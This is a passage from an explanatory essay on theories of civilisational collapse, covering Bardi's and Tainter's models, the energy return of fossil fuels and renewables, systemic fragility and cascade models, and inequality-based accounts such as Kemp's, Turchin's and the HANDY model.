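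Bardi and colleagues then plot production against the size of the bureaucracy and get a loop. The bureaucracy passes through every size twice, once while growing and once while shrinking, and production is lower the second time because society has used up resources in between. They conclude that halving the cost of bureaucracy during the decline would not restore the earlier prosperity. A mining town that had ten clerks when its mine was rich would not get the ore back by returning to ten clerks. They infer this from the shape of the loop and do not describe a run in which a government cuts its bureaucracy while everything else stays the same.

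The main practical difference between the two theories is whether a society can recover by cutting back. Tainter's theory implies that cutting back can restore a society's reserves. In the invented example used earlier to illustrate his curve, a society that went from a complexity of 14 back to 6 would keep the same benefit while using less than half the resources. If Bardi is right, cutting back may save something, but the society needs a new resource to recover.

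### What the model cannot show

In the 2018 version of their paper, Bardi, Falsini and Perissi used the bureaucracy as their measure of complexity and ended the summary by stating that the results "provide support for Tainter's hypothesis". In the published version (2019), they used the whole economy as the measure and dropped that sentence from the summary. They now attributed the decline to the exploitation of a non-renewable resource, though they still described the curve as similar to Tainter's.

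The later wording fits the model better. The two-stock version counts administrators as part of the economy, yet it produces a similar curve. Its economy shrinks only because resources run low, so it cannot show whether the cost of its institutions would make a society with plenty of resources collapse.

In their 2018 paper, Bardi and colleagues find loops in historical data when they plot Roman state income against the size of the army, American sperm oil output between 1820 and 1880 against the tonnage of the whaling fleet, and Japanese fish catches against spending on fishing. These cases reasonably illustrate what happens when people overuse a resource. But a whaling fleet has no provinces, taxes or courts, so a loop is not specific to political complexity. The model can also fit opposite outcomes. With some constants the bureaucracy disappears before the economy, which Bardi and colleagues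 compare to the Western Roman Empire, and with others it outlasts the economy, which they compare to Constantinople.

The model also assumes that nobody finds a substitute. Bardi and colleagues say that their model is simplified and does not describe any particular society, and that decline is unavoidable "unless new resources can be found". If the resource renews itself, their equations can produce repeated cycles instead of a single rise and fall. They also leave out governments that plan ahead, which they think have been rare in history. Whether the model applies to the industrial world therefore depends on whether that world must get its energy from a stock that runs down.

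### Tainter on energy, and the "Great Simplification"

Tainter agrees with much of this. He wrote in his 1988 book that the world seemed to have reached declining returns on at least fossil fuels, in a passage reproduced in Grid Insight's *collapse researcher calls for new energy sources* (2009). He later connected the falling returns on mining to EROI. He also describes an energy–complexity spiral, in which abundant energy lets a society become more complex, and the problems that complexity brings then require more energy.

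But Tainter does not think depletion can explain collapse by itself. In his 1988 book, he objects that dealing with shortages is one of the things complex societies do, so a historian has to explain why a society failed to deal with the one it faced. His own explanation is that the society could no longer spare the resources to solve the problem. He also doubts that consuming less is enough. A reader's comment under RealClimate's *Forced Responses* (2021) quotes his 2006 article to this effect, and a summary of his argument that solving ecological problems may take more energy.

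Others expect the spiral to reverse soon. Nate Hagens named his podcast The Great Simplification because he thinks the long history of solving problems by adding energy will reverse this century. He means that having less energy would force societies to simplify. A rapid simplification would be a collapse in Tainter's sense.

Resilience's *The Tainterian dynamic and the advent of the 'Great Simplification'* (2026) claims that this may be about to happen. A policy consultant wrote the essay under the pen name Paul Arbair, and the Post Carbon Institute, a nonprofit organisation, republished it in August 2026. Arbair suggests that the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the 2026 war in the Middle East have a common cause in the diminishing returns on complexity, and warns that the latest of these crises could bring down the global system. He argues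 that the spiral that raised industrial society could start to pull it down as fossil fuels become harder to extract and their pollution builds up.

Arbair acknowledges that Tainter is reluctant to apply the theory to current events, and leaves open whether the downward spiral has begun. Arbair gives no figures for how far surplus energy has fallen. The crises he lists are also poor evidence of depletion, since a war that stops oil tankers creates a shortage however much oil is in the ground. Tainter's own timescale is longer. According to a Utah State University profile, he thinks the reprieve provided by fossil energy is nearing its end and the world will probably face the consequences over the next century.

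### The reply from solar and wind power

Published figures often exaggerate both how high the EROI of fossil fuels once was and how much would be lost by switching to renewables. They are typically above 25, but they describe fuel as it leaves the ground, as Brockway, Owen and Brand-Correa (2019) point out in *Estimation of global final-stage energy-return-on-investment for fossil fuels*. Crude oil still has to be refined, and coal often has to go through a power station. Solar panels and wind turbines produce electricity directly, so a fair comparison has to measure fossil energy at the point of use too.

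*Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels* (Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the useful-stage EROI of fossil fuels fell from about 9.6 in 1971 to 8.5 in 2020. By the formula above, the share of energy left for society fell from about 90% to 88%. This change is too small to explain the crises on Arbair's list. The earlier study by Brockway and colleagues found a steeper fall, of roughly 23% in 16 years, and one of the researchers warned in the University of Leeds' *Fossil fuels offer a poor return on energy investment* that shortages might come suddenly. But even a 23% fall from an EROI of 10 would reduce society's share only from 90% to 87%.

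People use energy for heat, light and motion, but fossil fuels lose much of their energy before providing these. A petrol engine, for instance, loses most of its fuel's energy as waste heat. Aramendia and colleagues estimate that one unit of energy invested in fossil fuels returns 8.5 units at the point of use but only 3.5 units of useful energy. Electric devices waste much less, so a renewable source needs an EROI of only about 4.6 to match fossil fuels. The researchers' figures imply that roughly 85% of electricity becomes useful energy, so an EROI of 4.6 gives 3.9 useful units. After replacing the energy invested, both renewables and fossil fuels leave about 3.1 useful units.

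The median published EROI is 11.4 for solar panels and 23.6 for wind, well above the 4.6 needed to match fossil fuels across all uses. To match them at heating buildings and water, renewables would need an EROI of about 14, because burning gas for heat wastes little energy. Wind exceeds that figure, but solar does not. Heat pumps, which move heat instead of generating it, would solve much of this problem. If they took over most low-temperature heating, the EROI needed overall would fall to 2.2.

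Prices have also moved in favour of renewables. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report by the International Renewable Energy Agency (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), puts the average cost of electricity from new projects at $33 per megawatt-hour for onshore wind and $44 for solar. More than 90% of new large renewable projects undercut the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant. Batteries that can run for four hours cost about $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage, nearly 30% less than a year earlier. The foreword credits renewables with cushioning the shock when the Strait of Hormuz closed in early 2026, during the crisis that Arbair takes as a sign of breakdown. But the costs of solar and onshore wind are now falling more slowly, and expensive loans hold back construction in many countries.

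### The dispute over storage

Solar and wind power vary with the weather, and an EROI for a panel alone leaves out the energy needed to cover dark, windless weeks. Aramendia and colleagues adjust for this using eight published scenarios for Europe and the United States, in which grids store between 7% and 30% of solar and wind output and discard up to 14%. Solar and wind still have a higher EROI than the fossil fuel average in every scenario, though solar does not always have a higher EROI than coal or gas.

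Beck is much more pessimistic. He calculates the EROI of a Central European system that gets 80% of its electricity from wind and 20% from solar, using solar panels as the reference.

| System | EROI |
|---|---|
| Wind and solar without storage | 10.7–16.0 |
| With 1-hour batteries | 7.1–12.5 |
| With 24-hour batteries | 0.7–2.3 |
| With seasonal hydrogen storage | 3.4–7.7 |
| With pipeline gas as backup | 1.2–2.6 |

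A system with an EROI of 0.7 would use more energy than it delivered. But Beck's 24-hour battery is sized to supply a panel's maximum output for 24 hours, which comes to 24 kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt of panels. In Central Europe, a kilowatt of panels produces only about 3.2 kilowatt-hours on an average day, so the battery holds more than a week's output. By Beck's method, a system whose battery held one average day's output would have an EROI of roughly 4 to 8.5.

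The falling price of batteries is consistent with his figures. He assumes that manufacturing takes 0.3 to 0.7 megawatt-hours of energy for each kilowatt-hour of storage. A manufacturer selling batteries at $140 per kilowatt-hour could afford even the higher amount as long as energy cost well under $200 per megawatt-hour, and coal costs far less than that.

Beck's result for gas comes from counting the fuel that gas plants burn as an energy investment. Lloyd-Hurwitz and colleagues exclude the energy in the gas itself, as analysts normally do. By Beck's rule, an ordinary gas plant would have an EROI below 1, because it burns more energy than it delivers as electricity. The figure therefore doesn't indicate whether a mixed system can support a complex society.

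Hydrogen storage is the more serious problem, and it is needed because batteries cannot store summer power for the winter. Beck cites a Royal Society estimate that a highly renewable British grid would need more than 100 terawatt-hours of storage, about a third of a year's demand. It takes nearly three units of electricity to get one back from hydrogen. Beck assumes that 15% to 30% of yearly demand must come from stored hydrogen. He leaves out the energy needed to build the storage equipment, and including it would lower the EROI further. His EROI range of 3.4 to 7.7 includes the 4.6 that Aramendia and colleagues think would match fossil fuels. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different boundaries, but it suggests that a Central European grid relying heavily on hydrogen might deliver less useful energy per unit invested than fossil fuels do now.

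Sunnier countries have an easier task. Lloyd-Hurwitz and colleagues estimate that Australia's electricity system, including storage, will keep an EROI of about 10 throughout its move to renewables. They combined published figures for each technology. Discarding implausibly low figures, such as those below 1, may have raised the average. Their estimate excludes the fuel that vehicles and factories burn directly.

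The strongest evidence goes against the claim that a shortage of surplus energy is already bringing industrial society down, but it does not show that every region can replace fossil fuels without a loss. Plentiful electricity also would not restore exhausted soils or fisheries. Builders have to use most of the energy for a solar or wind farm before it produces anything. Aramendia and colleagues estimate that a solar farm takes 0.7 to 3.1 years to produce that much energy, and a wind farm 0.9 to 1.9 years. If countries built very quickly, they could have less energy for other uses for a while, even if the finished system eventually supplied more.

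## The view that close connection, not cost, makes modern systems fragile

Theorists of systemic risk argue that a society with cheap energy and good returns on its complexity could still break down. They worry about fragility, a system's tendency to suffer disproportionate damage from a shock, which they attribute to the way its parts depend on one another. Suppose every shop in a country replaces cash with a single electronic payment network that costs half as much to run. By Tainter's reasoning this is a good investment, because the benefit stays the same and the cost falls. But if the network fails for a week, people may go hungry because they cannot pay for food, even though the warehouses are full.

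Tainter's theory explains why a society may lack the reserves to survive a large shock, while theories of systemic risk explain how a small shock can become a large one. In the Globe and Mail's *Prepare Today for Tomorrow's Breakdown*, the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon argues that Tainter does not fully explain why the consequences of rising complexity are sometimes so bad. To explain this, he draws on the ecologist Buzz Holling, who argued that forests and economies alike tend to become more connected and efficient over time, whether or not this solves any problem. Such systems become well adapted to a narrow range of conditions, and a shock outside that range spreads quickly through their connections.

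Diminishing returns and close connection can call for opposite remedies. To get a better return on its spending, a government might close a second payment network that adds nothing in an ordinary year, but it would keep the network if it feared spreading failures. Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025), in *Global Systemic Stresses*, list excessive connection and diminishing returns on growth as separate weaknesses of complex systems.

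### How small risks add up

In *The fragile world hypothesis*, the risk researcher David Manheim (2020) argues that growing technological complexity could lead to catastrophe. He uses a standard formula to show how small risks combine in the simplest fragile system, one that stops if any of its parts stops. If each part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ in a given year, the chance that all the parts keep working is Π(1 − Fᵢ), the product of their individual chances of working. The chance that the system fails that year is therefore 1 − Π(1 − Fᵢ).

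In Manheim's example, an old family farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals. If each had a 1% chance of failing in a year, the farm's chance of failing was 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. A modern farm also needs satellite positioning, computer chips, internet access and much else. If it has a hundred necessary parts, each with the same 1% chance of failing, the farm's chance of failing is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

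If every part has a backup that also has a 1% chance of failing, and the two fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But a part and its backup may fail for the same reason, as when a flood reaches a main generator and its spare in the same basement. The table includes a case where a tenth of all failures affect both the part and its backup.

| System | Chance of losing each part and any backup | Chance that the system fails |
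|---|---|---|
| 100 parts, no backups | 1% | 63% |
| 100 parts, independent backups | 0.01% | 1% |
| 100 parts, backups that share a tenth of failures | 0.11% | 10% |
| 1,000 parts, independent backups | 0.01% | 10% |

Adding backups doubles the number of parts from 100 to 200, yet it can reduce the risk from 63% to 1%. Even the system with 1,000 parts and 1,000 backups is much safer than the one with 100 parts and none. Fragility therefore depends less on the number of parts than on whether the system can do without a given part, and whether the part and its backup can fail from a shared cause.

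Manheim contrasts engineering with ecology. In an ecosystem, several species may do the same job, and a disease that kills one may spare the others. Engineers often back up a device or program with a second copy, which has the same flaws. Shared causes of failure also make it harder for people to help one another. A farmer with a broken plough could borrow a neighbour's, but if every farm relies on the same remote servers, an outage affects the neighbours too.

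The formula gives only the chance that a system stops, not how long it stays stopped or how many people suffer. A system that fails in most years but restarts within an hour causes only minor disruption.

### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim's hypothesis builds on one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. An example would be a nuclear bomb that anybody could make from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop every dangerous individual,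 no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation if they could. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

Manheim suggests that civilisation could collapse without ever drawing a black ball. Each white or grey ball may be safe enough by itself, but the whole system may become fragile as inventions come to depend on one another. He proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, this fragility will increase until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. If so, Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis would also be true, though for a different reason. Such a collapse could happen without anyone intending harm, so better policing would not remove the danger. Manheim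 instead recommends more investment in technologies that promote resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep the same essential functions.

A collapse can be "almost certain" without being likely soon, because any fixed yearly risk adds up to near certainty over unlimited time. A collapse with a yearly chance of 0.1% has a 63% chance of happening within a thousand years. Manheim's distinctive claim is that the risk grows as technology develops. He gives no date and thinks the risk to modern farming is probably not critical yet.

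The hypothesis depends on three assumptions about individual systems, and Manheim says it fails if any of them is false. One is that new technology will keep favouring efficiency over resilience in at least one critical system, such as farming, communication or transport. Inventors could make this assumption false by making all such systems more resilient. They have arguably made some areas of computing more resilient already, since spreading work across many machines can improve both speed and reliability.

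Manheim also assumes that economic growth will not make resources so plentiful that backups cost next to nothing. The technologist Eric Drexler has imagined a future this rich. People could then afford to protect everything, unless fierce competition used up the new wealth.

The remaining assumption, which Manheim considers particularly critical, is that weaknesses are hard to find. Engineers can prepare for the faults they expect, but their designs may have no protection against others. If they could identify weaknesses easily, they could put backups exactly where they were needed. Mathematical proofs that software is safe might help.

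Fragile systems would bring down civilisation only under three further conditions:

- People have no simpler system to return to. A dairy farm that once kept paper records may now rely on ordering software, and the workers who knew the old routine may have left.
- Failures are rare enough for dependence to build up. By the time a flaw causes a disaster, engineers may have added four or five more layers of technology on top of it.
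- Failures are linked, either because each one causes the next or because many systems rely on the same component.

The owners of a system with a 63% chance of failing each year would soon have to fix it, but a system with a 1% chance might run for decades while other systems came to depend on it. Manheim therefore argues that moderate spending on safety can increase the danger of collapse, because it prevents many of the small failures that would have revealed weaknesses.

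This makes the hypothesis difficult to test. A long period without disasters could mean that systems are becoming safer, but Manheim would also expect one before a collapse. Checking whether backups are independent and whether operators can still manage without their computers would provide better evidence. Manheim cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, which found that 12% to 13% of their direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further up the supply chain. That is evidence of hidden shared dependence, but a single measurement cannot show that it is growing. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which collapse is a serious possibility but not inevitable.

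### Why firms underinvest in shared resilience

Manheim argues that the resilience of an economy is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they pay for it. A firm's owners cannot lose more than the firm is worth, however much damage its failure causes elsewhere. Suppose a chipmaker worth $100 million has a 1% chance each year of a fire that would destroy it and cost its customers $400 million. A backup factory would remove the risk for $3 million a year. It would save the owners an average of only $1 million a year, so they have no reason to build it, even though it would save society an average of $5 million a year.

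The customers could pay for the backup factory themselves, but only if they knew about the risk, and firms often do not know who supplies their suppliers. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory.

Even if every firm protects itself sensibly, the economy as a whole may be fragile. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) models an economy in which each firm needs several custom-made inputs and has more than one possible supplier for each. Every link to a supplier has some chance of working, and a firm can pay to raise that chance. A firm can produce only if it obtains all its inputs, so its suppliers must have obtained theirs too.

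Suppose each firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each, in a very long supply chain. Let x be the chance that a link works and r the share of firms that can produce. A given supplier then delivers with probability xr. Both suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − xr)², and the firm needs both inputs, so

r = (1 − (1 − xr)²)²

If links work 90% of the time, about 97% of firms can produce. If they work 85% of the time, about 86% of firms can, but at 84% none can. A fire at one factory does little harm in this economy, but a small problem that weakens every link, such as tighter credit or poorer enforcement of contracts, can be disastrous.

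A planner seeking the best result for society would never choose to be so close to the edge of collapse. Elliott and colleagues show that firms acting in their own interest can still end up there, under a range of conditions rather than by rare coincidence. Near the edge, each firm gains less from investing in its own links when other firms invest more in theirs.

This result also connects systemic risk with Tainter's theory. As productivity falls relative to the cost of maintaining links, the model economy moves from safety to the edge of collapse, and then to a state in which firms cannot sustain production. Falling returns could therefore make a closely connected economy fragile as well as drain its reserves. But the sudden drop occurs only because firms need several specialised inputs, and a firm that can buy standard parts from anyone is much less exposed.

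### Cascades between networks

Some networks depend on each other. Computers need electricity, for example, and power stations need computers to control them. In 2010, the physicist Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues published a model in *Nature* of how failures could pass back and forth between two such networks. An earlier version, *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), sets out the mathematics.

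In the model, each power station depends on one computer, and that computer depends on the same power station. Each also has to stay connected to the main cluster of its own network. A cascade then proceeds as follows:

1. Some power stations fail at random, and the computers that depend on them fail too.
2. These losses cut other computers off from the main computer network, so they also stop working.
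3. The power stations that relied on those computers fail, which cuts off more power stations.
4. The process repeats until the failures stop or both networks have fallen apart.

Assume that the links within each network are random and that the nodes (power stations or computers) have an average of k links each. A single network keeps a main cluster as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the first failure. For two interdependent networks, the threshold is about 2.46/k. With an average of four links per node, a single network can therefore survive an initial loss of up to 75% of its nodes, but the interdependent pair can survive a loss of only about 39%.

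The two systems also break down differently. The main cluster of the single network shrinks gradually, and it still contains about 54% of the original nodes after 39% have been lost. Just before the interdependent pair reaches its threshold, about 31% of the nodes still work, and a slightly larger initial loss leaves almost none. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, describes the same contrast between gradual breakdown in isolated networks and abrupt collapse in interdependent ones.

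Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, nodes with many links, offer less protection in interdependent networks than in single ones. A single network with a few large hubs withstands random failures well because the hubs hold it together. But when two networks depend on each other, a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node is cut off.

These results are exact for the model, but real power grids work differently. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014) compares a simple model of this kind with three that represent the physics of electricity. In the simple model, the system is safest with no connection between the power and communication networks, but in the physical models, more connection made it less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case. This is plausibly because communication helps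 operators respond before a fault spreads. So the network theory shows that mutual dependence can cause sudden collapse, but not that every new connection makes collapse more likely.

### Synchronous failure

Interdependence can also link larger systems, such as food, energy and finance. *Synchronous failure* (Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues, 2015) argues that future crises will increasingly strike several of these systems at once. It attributes this to three long-term trends: human activity has grown very large relative to nature, its parts have become more closely connected, and institutions and technologies have become more alike. Connection and similarity reinforce each other, since similar systems are easier to connect and connected systems tend to become more alike.

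These trends make three processes more likely. In a "long fuse big bang", stress builds up slowly until it exceeds a system's capacity to cope, and the system changes suddenly. In "simultaneous stresses", several pressures combine, sometimes causing a crisis that none would cause alone. In a "ramifying cascade", a sudden failure spreads from one part of a network to others.

A crisis might combine all three. A region might run down its grain stores over twenty years while its power stations age. If a drought then damages the crops and leaves too little river water to cool the power stations, farmers lose the electricity they need to pump water, and the food shortage worsens. The decline takes decades and happens mostly within each system, but the failures that follow may spread from one system to the other in days.

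Links between systems can make simultaneous crises much more common. If food and energy crises each occurred independently in 5% of years, both would occur in the same year about once in 400 years. If half of all food crises came with an energy crisis, the two would coincide about once in 40 years, even though each still occurred in only 5% of years.

A global crisis could also leave fewer places able to help. When the Soviet Union fell, much of the world was unaffected and could provide money and knowledge for rebuilding. Homer-Dixon and colleagues think affected societies will have less access to such help in a tightly connected world.

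Energy is especially important to this argument because trade, transport and the internet all need large amounts of it, so an energy shock can strain many systems at once. Homer-Dixon and colleagues suggest, as a provisional hypothesis, that the global energy system helps to synchronise crises. Tainter and the biophysical economists also worry about energy, but the danger here is that many systems depend on the same supply, so a brief interruption could cause a crisis even if energy remained plentiful in the long run.

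Homer-Dixon and colleagues illustrate their framework with the financial, food and energy crises of 2008. Those examples fit it well, but evidence from a single year cannot show that such crises are becoming more common. They suggest a better test, which is to list the crises of the past century and look for trends in their frequency, type and severity. They also accept that crises can lead people to innovate, and describe the future as a race between worsening problems and humanity's improving ability to solve them.

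### Hazard, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025), by Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, applies these ideas to global catastrophes. It adds two concepts, amplification and latent risk, to the usual ones of hazard and vulnerability. Amplification is the process by which a hazard causes far more harm than its direct impact. Latent risk is a danger that stays dormant until conditions change.

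The dairy farm that relies on ordering software illustrates all four. A server failure is the hazard. The farm's lack of a backup is a vulnerability, which exists even when the servers work. The failure is amplified if it stops the farm from ordering feed, so that its cows produce less milk and the local cheese factory has to close. The loss of the old paper-based skills is a latent risk, because it does no harm until the farm needs them.

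Latent risk matters most after some other disaster. Arnscheidt and colleagues give the example of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. This might work for decades, but if a catastrophe suddenly stopped the spraying, the planet would warm rapidly. A list of separate hazards could easily miss this danger, because it arises only when something else stops the spraying.

Arnscheidt and colleagues identify three main sources of growing vulnerability: closer global connections, less diversity, and greater dependence on advanced technology. Food production shows all three. It relies heavily on a few grain species, companies and exporting countries, and on fertiliser and machinery that most people now need to survive. These arrangements have also greatly increased harvests. Companies and governments gain from the extra output immediately, while the risk falls on the whole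 world, so they have little incentive to choose a safer but less productive system.

The framework helps researchers look for dangers beyond the initial hazard, but it does not measure them. Arnscheidt and colleagues accept that connections and technology protect people from many small shocks, but argue that both make a global catastrophe more likely. They borrow the example of a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all fall. Suppose that tying them reduces each ladder's daily chance of falling from 1% to 0.1%. The average number of falls drops by 90%, but the chance of losing all hundred on the same day rises from practically zero to 0.1%.

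## The view that inequality and coercion wear states down

Tainter mostly measures the costs and benefits of complexity for a society as a whole. But suppose a new irrigation tax takes 1,000 sacks of grain a year from farmers, and the canals it funds bring their landlords 1,200. The society gains 200 sacks, but most of its members are worse off. Writers in another tradition think totals like this hide the real cause of collapse, which is that a minority weakens the state by taking more and more from everyone else.

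Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that inequality and coercion wear states down. He considers "civilisation" a propaganda term and uses "Goliath" instead, meaning a society built on several hierarchies enforced with violence, such as rulers over subjects, masters over slaves and men over women.

### How domination begins and grows

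In an interview with The Great Simplification (2025), Kemp said that a food surplus can produce a Goliath only if it is "lootable", meaning easy to see, steal and store. Wheat ripens in plain view and can keep for decades. People in Papua New Guinea took up farming at about the same time as the Egyptians, but they grew bananas, yams and taro, which do not keep for long, and they never formed a state. Kemp added that a small group must also be able to monopolise the best weapons, such as bronze swords, and that ordinary people must find it hard to leave.

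*The people's history of collapse* (Jehn, 2025), a detailed summary of the book, illustrates this with a fishing village. One family finds the best fishing spot and smokes its catch to preserve it. In bad years it feeds its neighbours, who then owe it favours. Later it arms some followers to guard the stored fish. Villagers who object cannot overpower the family, and they cannot easily leave because they all live off the same river. The family's children inherit its position.

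Kemp uses "extraction" for the energy, labour and wealth that elites take from other people and from nature. He argues that it grows because people can use power to get more power. The value of land and other capital tends to rise faster than wages, and rich people can buy followers, influence and soldiers. Corruption spreads, elites fight over offices, and armies conquer distant places that cost more than they yield. A small ruling group also responds badly to approaching disasters, because its members are protected from the early effects and profit from things as they are. Kemp calls this process "diminishing returns on extraction". It weakens the state until a war, drought or epidemic destroys it.

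This ending is nearly the same as Tainter's, since both describe a society that has no reserves left. Tainter thinks the society used them to solve problems, while Kemp thinks its elites took them.

### The evidence in *Goliath's Curse*

Kemp started with a database of about 440 states that records when each began and ended and why scholars think it ended. Only a small share of them collapsed by his definition, which requires several structures of power, such as the government and the economy, to break up together. He also drew on a collection of about 150 historical crises and studied a couple of dozen societies in depth. The evidence that inequality causes collapse therefore comes from far fewer cases than the database contains. The written record is also very selective. The sociologist Stephen Riggins notes in his review, *Goliath's Curse* (Peace Magazine, 2026), that Kemp is aware it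 omits 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia.

The pattern is clearest in early settlements. Many began with little sign of rank, then gained temples and a few large houses, and later emptied or broke up in violence, often after a drought. Kemp gives timelines of this sequence for places as far apart as Çatalhöyük in Turkey and Tiwanaku in the Andes. But a village that grows for centuries may also exhaust its soil and firewood, so the order of events does not show that inequality drove people out.

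The archaeologist Peter Peregrine provides better evidence by comparing societies whose climate cooled by roughly 1°C in late antiquity. The societies that cooled most did not always change most, which suggests that some were more vulnerable than others. Societies with wider political participation fared better. That fits Kemp's theory, although participation may have coincided with other advantages, such as smaller size.

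Chinese history also provides some support. Jehn reports that emperors with less extractive policies tended to stay on the throne longer. But they could afford only smaller armies, which made their states more likely to be conquered. Kemp uses this trade-off to explain why Goliaths spread across the world even though, in his view, most people were worse off in them.

Reviewers have objected that Kemp attributes too much to a single cause. Riggins thinks Kemp exaggerates the harm inequality does and says little about the culture that gives people's lives meaning. Riggins also thinks the chapters on the future are the weakest, perhaps because past collapses are a poor guide to it.

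### Whether people lived better after a collapse

Kemp's publisher, Penguin, describes past collapses as "usually a blessing for most of the population". Kemp is more careful, saying that a townsperson in Roman Britain might have seen the markets, baths and coinage disappear within a lifetime, while a peasant in Spain might have noticed little change except in the language the tax collector spoke. Jehn adds that regions which had specialised in one product for the imperial market suffered badly when long-distance trade ended.

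The main evidence for a benefit comes from skeletons. After the Western Roman Empire fell, people were taller and had fewer bone lesions and fewer holes in their teeth. Kemp offers three explanations:

- There were fewer people, so labour was scarce and workers could demand more.
- Farmers no longer had to grow so much grain for taxes, and people ate more meat and dairy.
- The elite took less. Near the end of the empire, according to Kemp, the richest 1.5% captured about a third of all output.

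Only the last two explanations attribute the better health to the end of the state. The Black Death also made survivors taller and better paid, as Kemp points out, but the kingdom of England survived. Better health after a fall in population is therefore weak evidence that people gained from losing their government. This evidence also leaves out anyone who died during the collapse.

A reader commenting on Jehn's article raises two more problems by quoting the historian Bret Devereaux. Devereaux describes a 2019 study by Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk, which found that Romans became shorter as the population grew, even though their diet and other living standards improved. The researchers blame disease, which spread more easily in a crowded empire with busy trade routes. Devereaux also suspects that the skeletons are a biased sample, because wealthy Romans usually cremated their dead,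 so their bones are missing, while later elites buried theirs.

Tainter also thinks that many people gained when Rome fell. This is plausible for slaves who became free and farmers who escaped a ruinous tax, but the skeletons do not show that most people gained. Neither writer extends the claim to a collapse today, which both expect to be far deadlier.

### Structural-demographic theory

Kemp borrows part of his account from structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone originated and the complexity scientist Peter Turchin developed into mathematical models. It explains political breakdown through the relations between ordinary people, elites and the state. The usual sequence is as follows:

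1. The number of people looking for work or land grows faster than the demand for labour, and wages fall behind output.
2. Landowners and employers keep the difference. Turchin calls this the "wealth pump". The rich become richer and more numerous.
3. More people now want elite positions than there are positions to fill, which Turchin calls elite overproduction. Some of the losers turn against the government and recruit supporters among the poor.
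4. The state spends more on order and on rewards for its allies, but the rich resist taxes. It falls into debt and may fail to pay its soldiers.
5. Rebellion or civil war follows. It often continues until enough elites have died or lost their wealth, and then wages recover and the cycle can begin again.

Competition for elite positions can worsen quickly. If 1,200 people compete for 1,000 posts, 200 miss out. If the number of candidates rises by half, to 1,800, then 800 miss out, four times as many.

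Turchin combines the pressures in a political stress index, which multiplies measures of popular discontent, elite competition and the state's financial distress. If all three rise by half, the index more than triples (1.5³ ≈ 3.4). Multiplying them means that popular poverty alone produces little stress while the elites are united and the state is solvent. This may be why Maya peasants bore heavy demands for centuries without bringing down their rulers.

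In 2010, Turchin forecast in *Nature* that political instability would rise in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. The unrest in the United States in 2020 fits this forecast well, but one successful forecast is a weak test of his theory.

The main criticism is that the theory reduces history to a few quantities that happen to be measurable. For most early states, researchers have no wage series or count of would-be officials and must use stand-ins such as coin hoards or skeletal height, which leaves them room to choose the ones that fit the theory. Supporters reply that only large samples can reveal general patterns, and that it is even easier to choose case studies that fit.

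The theory also predicts rebellions and revolutions rather than collapse. As Roman notes, Turchin and others developed it to explain those events. The French Revolution destroyed a monarchy and much of its elite, but the state that emerged was more centralised and had a larger army. The theory needs a further condition, such as Tainter's power vacuum, to explain how a revolution could lead to a loss of complexity.

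Kemp disagrees with Turchin about how elites behave. He thinks they cooperate as well as compete, as when rival oil companies lobby together against climate policy.

### The HANDY model

The best-known formal model of inequality and collapse is HANDY, short for "human and nature dynamics", which Safa Motesharrei, Jorge Rivas and Eugenia Kalnay published in 2014. Its four stocks are commoners, elites, nature and accumulated wealth.

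- Nature regrows by itself, and commoners deplete it by working.
- Their work turns nature into wealth, such as stored food.
- Both classes consume wealth. Each member of the elite consumes κ times as much as a commoner and produces nothing.
- When wealth runs short, everyone's consumption falls by the same proportion. People who get less than a basic ration die sooner.

With the standard settings, each class has a birth rate of 3% a year. The death rate is 1% for people with a full ration and rises to 7% for people with nothing. The number of commoners is therefore stable when they get two-thirds of a ration, because their death rate then rises by a third of the 6-point difference, to 3%.

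If κ is 10, a member of the elite still gets nearly seven rations when a commoner gets two-thirds of one. The elite death rate stays at 1%, so their numbers keep growing by 2% a year and they take more of the wealth, which pushes the commoners into famine. By the time the elites go hungry, the commoners are down to a tenth of a ration and dying at more than 6% a year, so the society is losing the workers who feed it. In one run with much greater inequality, the society looks sustainable for a long time before it loses its workers, and nature recovers once they are gone. If the commoners also deplete nature too fast, nature collapses too.

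Motesharrei and colleagues conclude that a society can avoid collapse if it uses nature at a sustainable rate and shares its wealth fairly equally. But part of this result follows from the model's assumptions. When both classes have the same birth rate, the model has no steady state in which elites consume even slightly more than commoners, because the better-fed class always grows faster. Different birth rates can produce one, but the commoners may be starving. For example, if elites consume ten times as much as commoners (κ = 10), birth rates of 6.5% for commoners and 2% for elites would keep both populations stable, with the commoners living on a twelfth of a ration.

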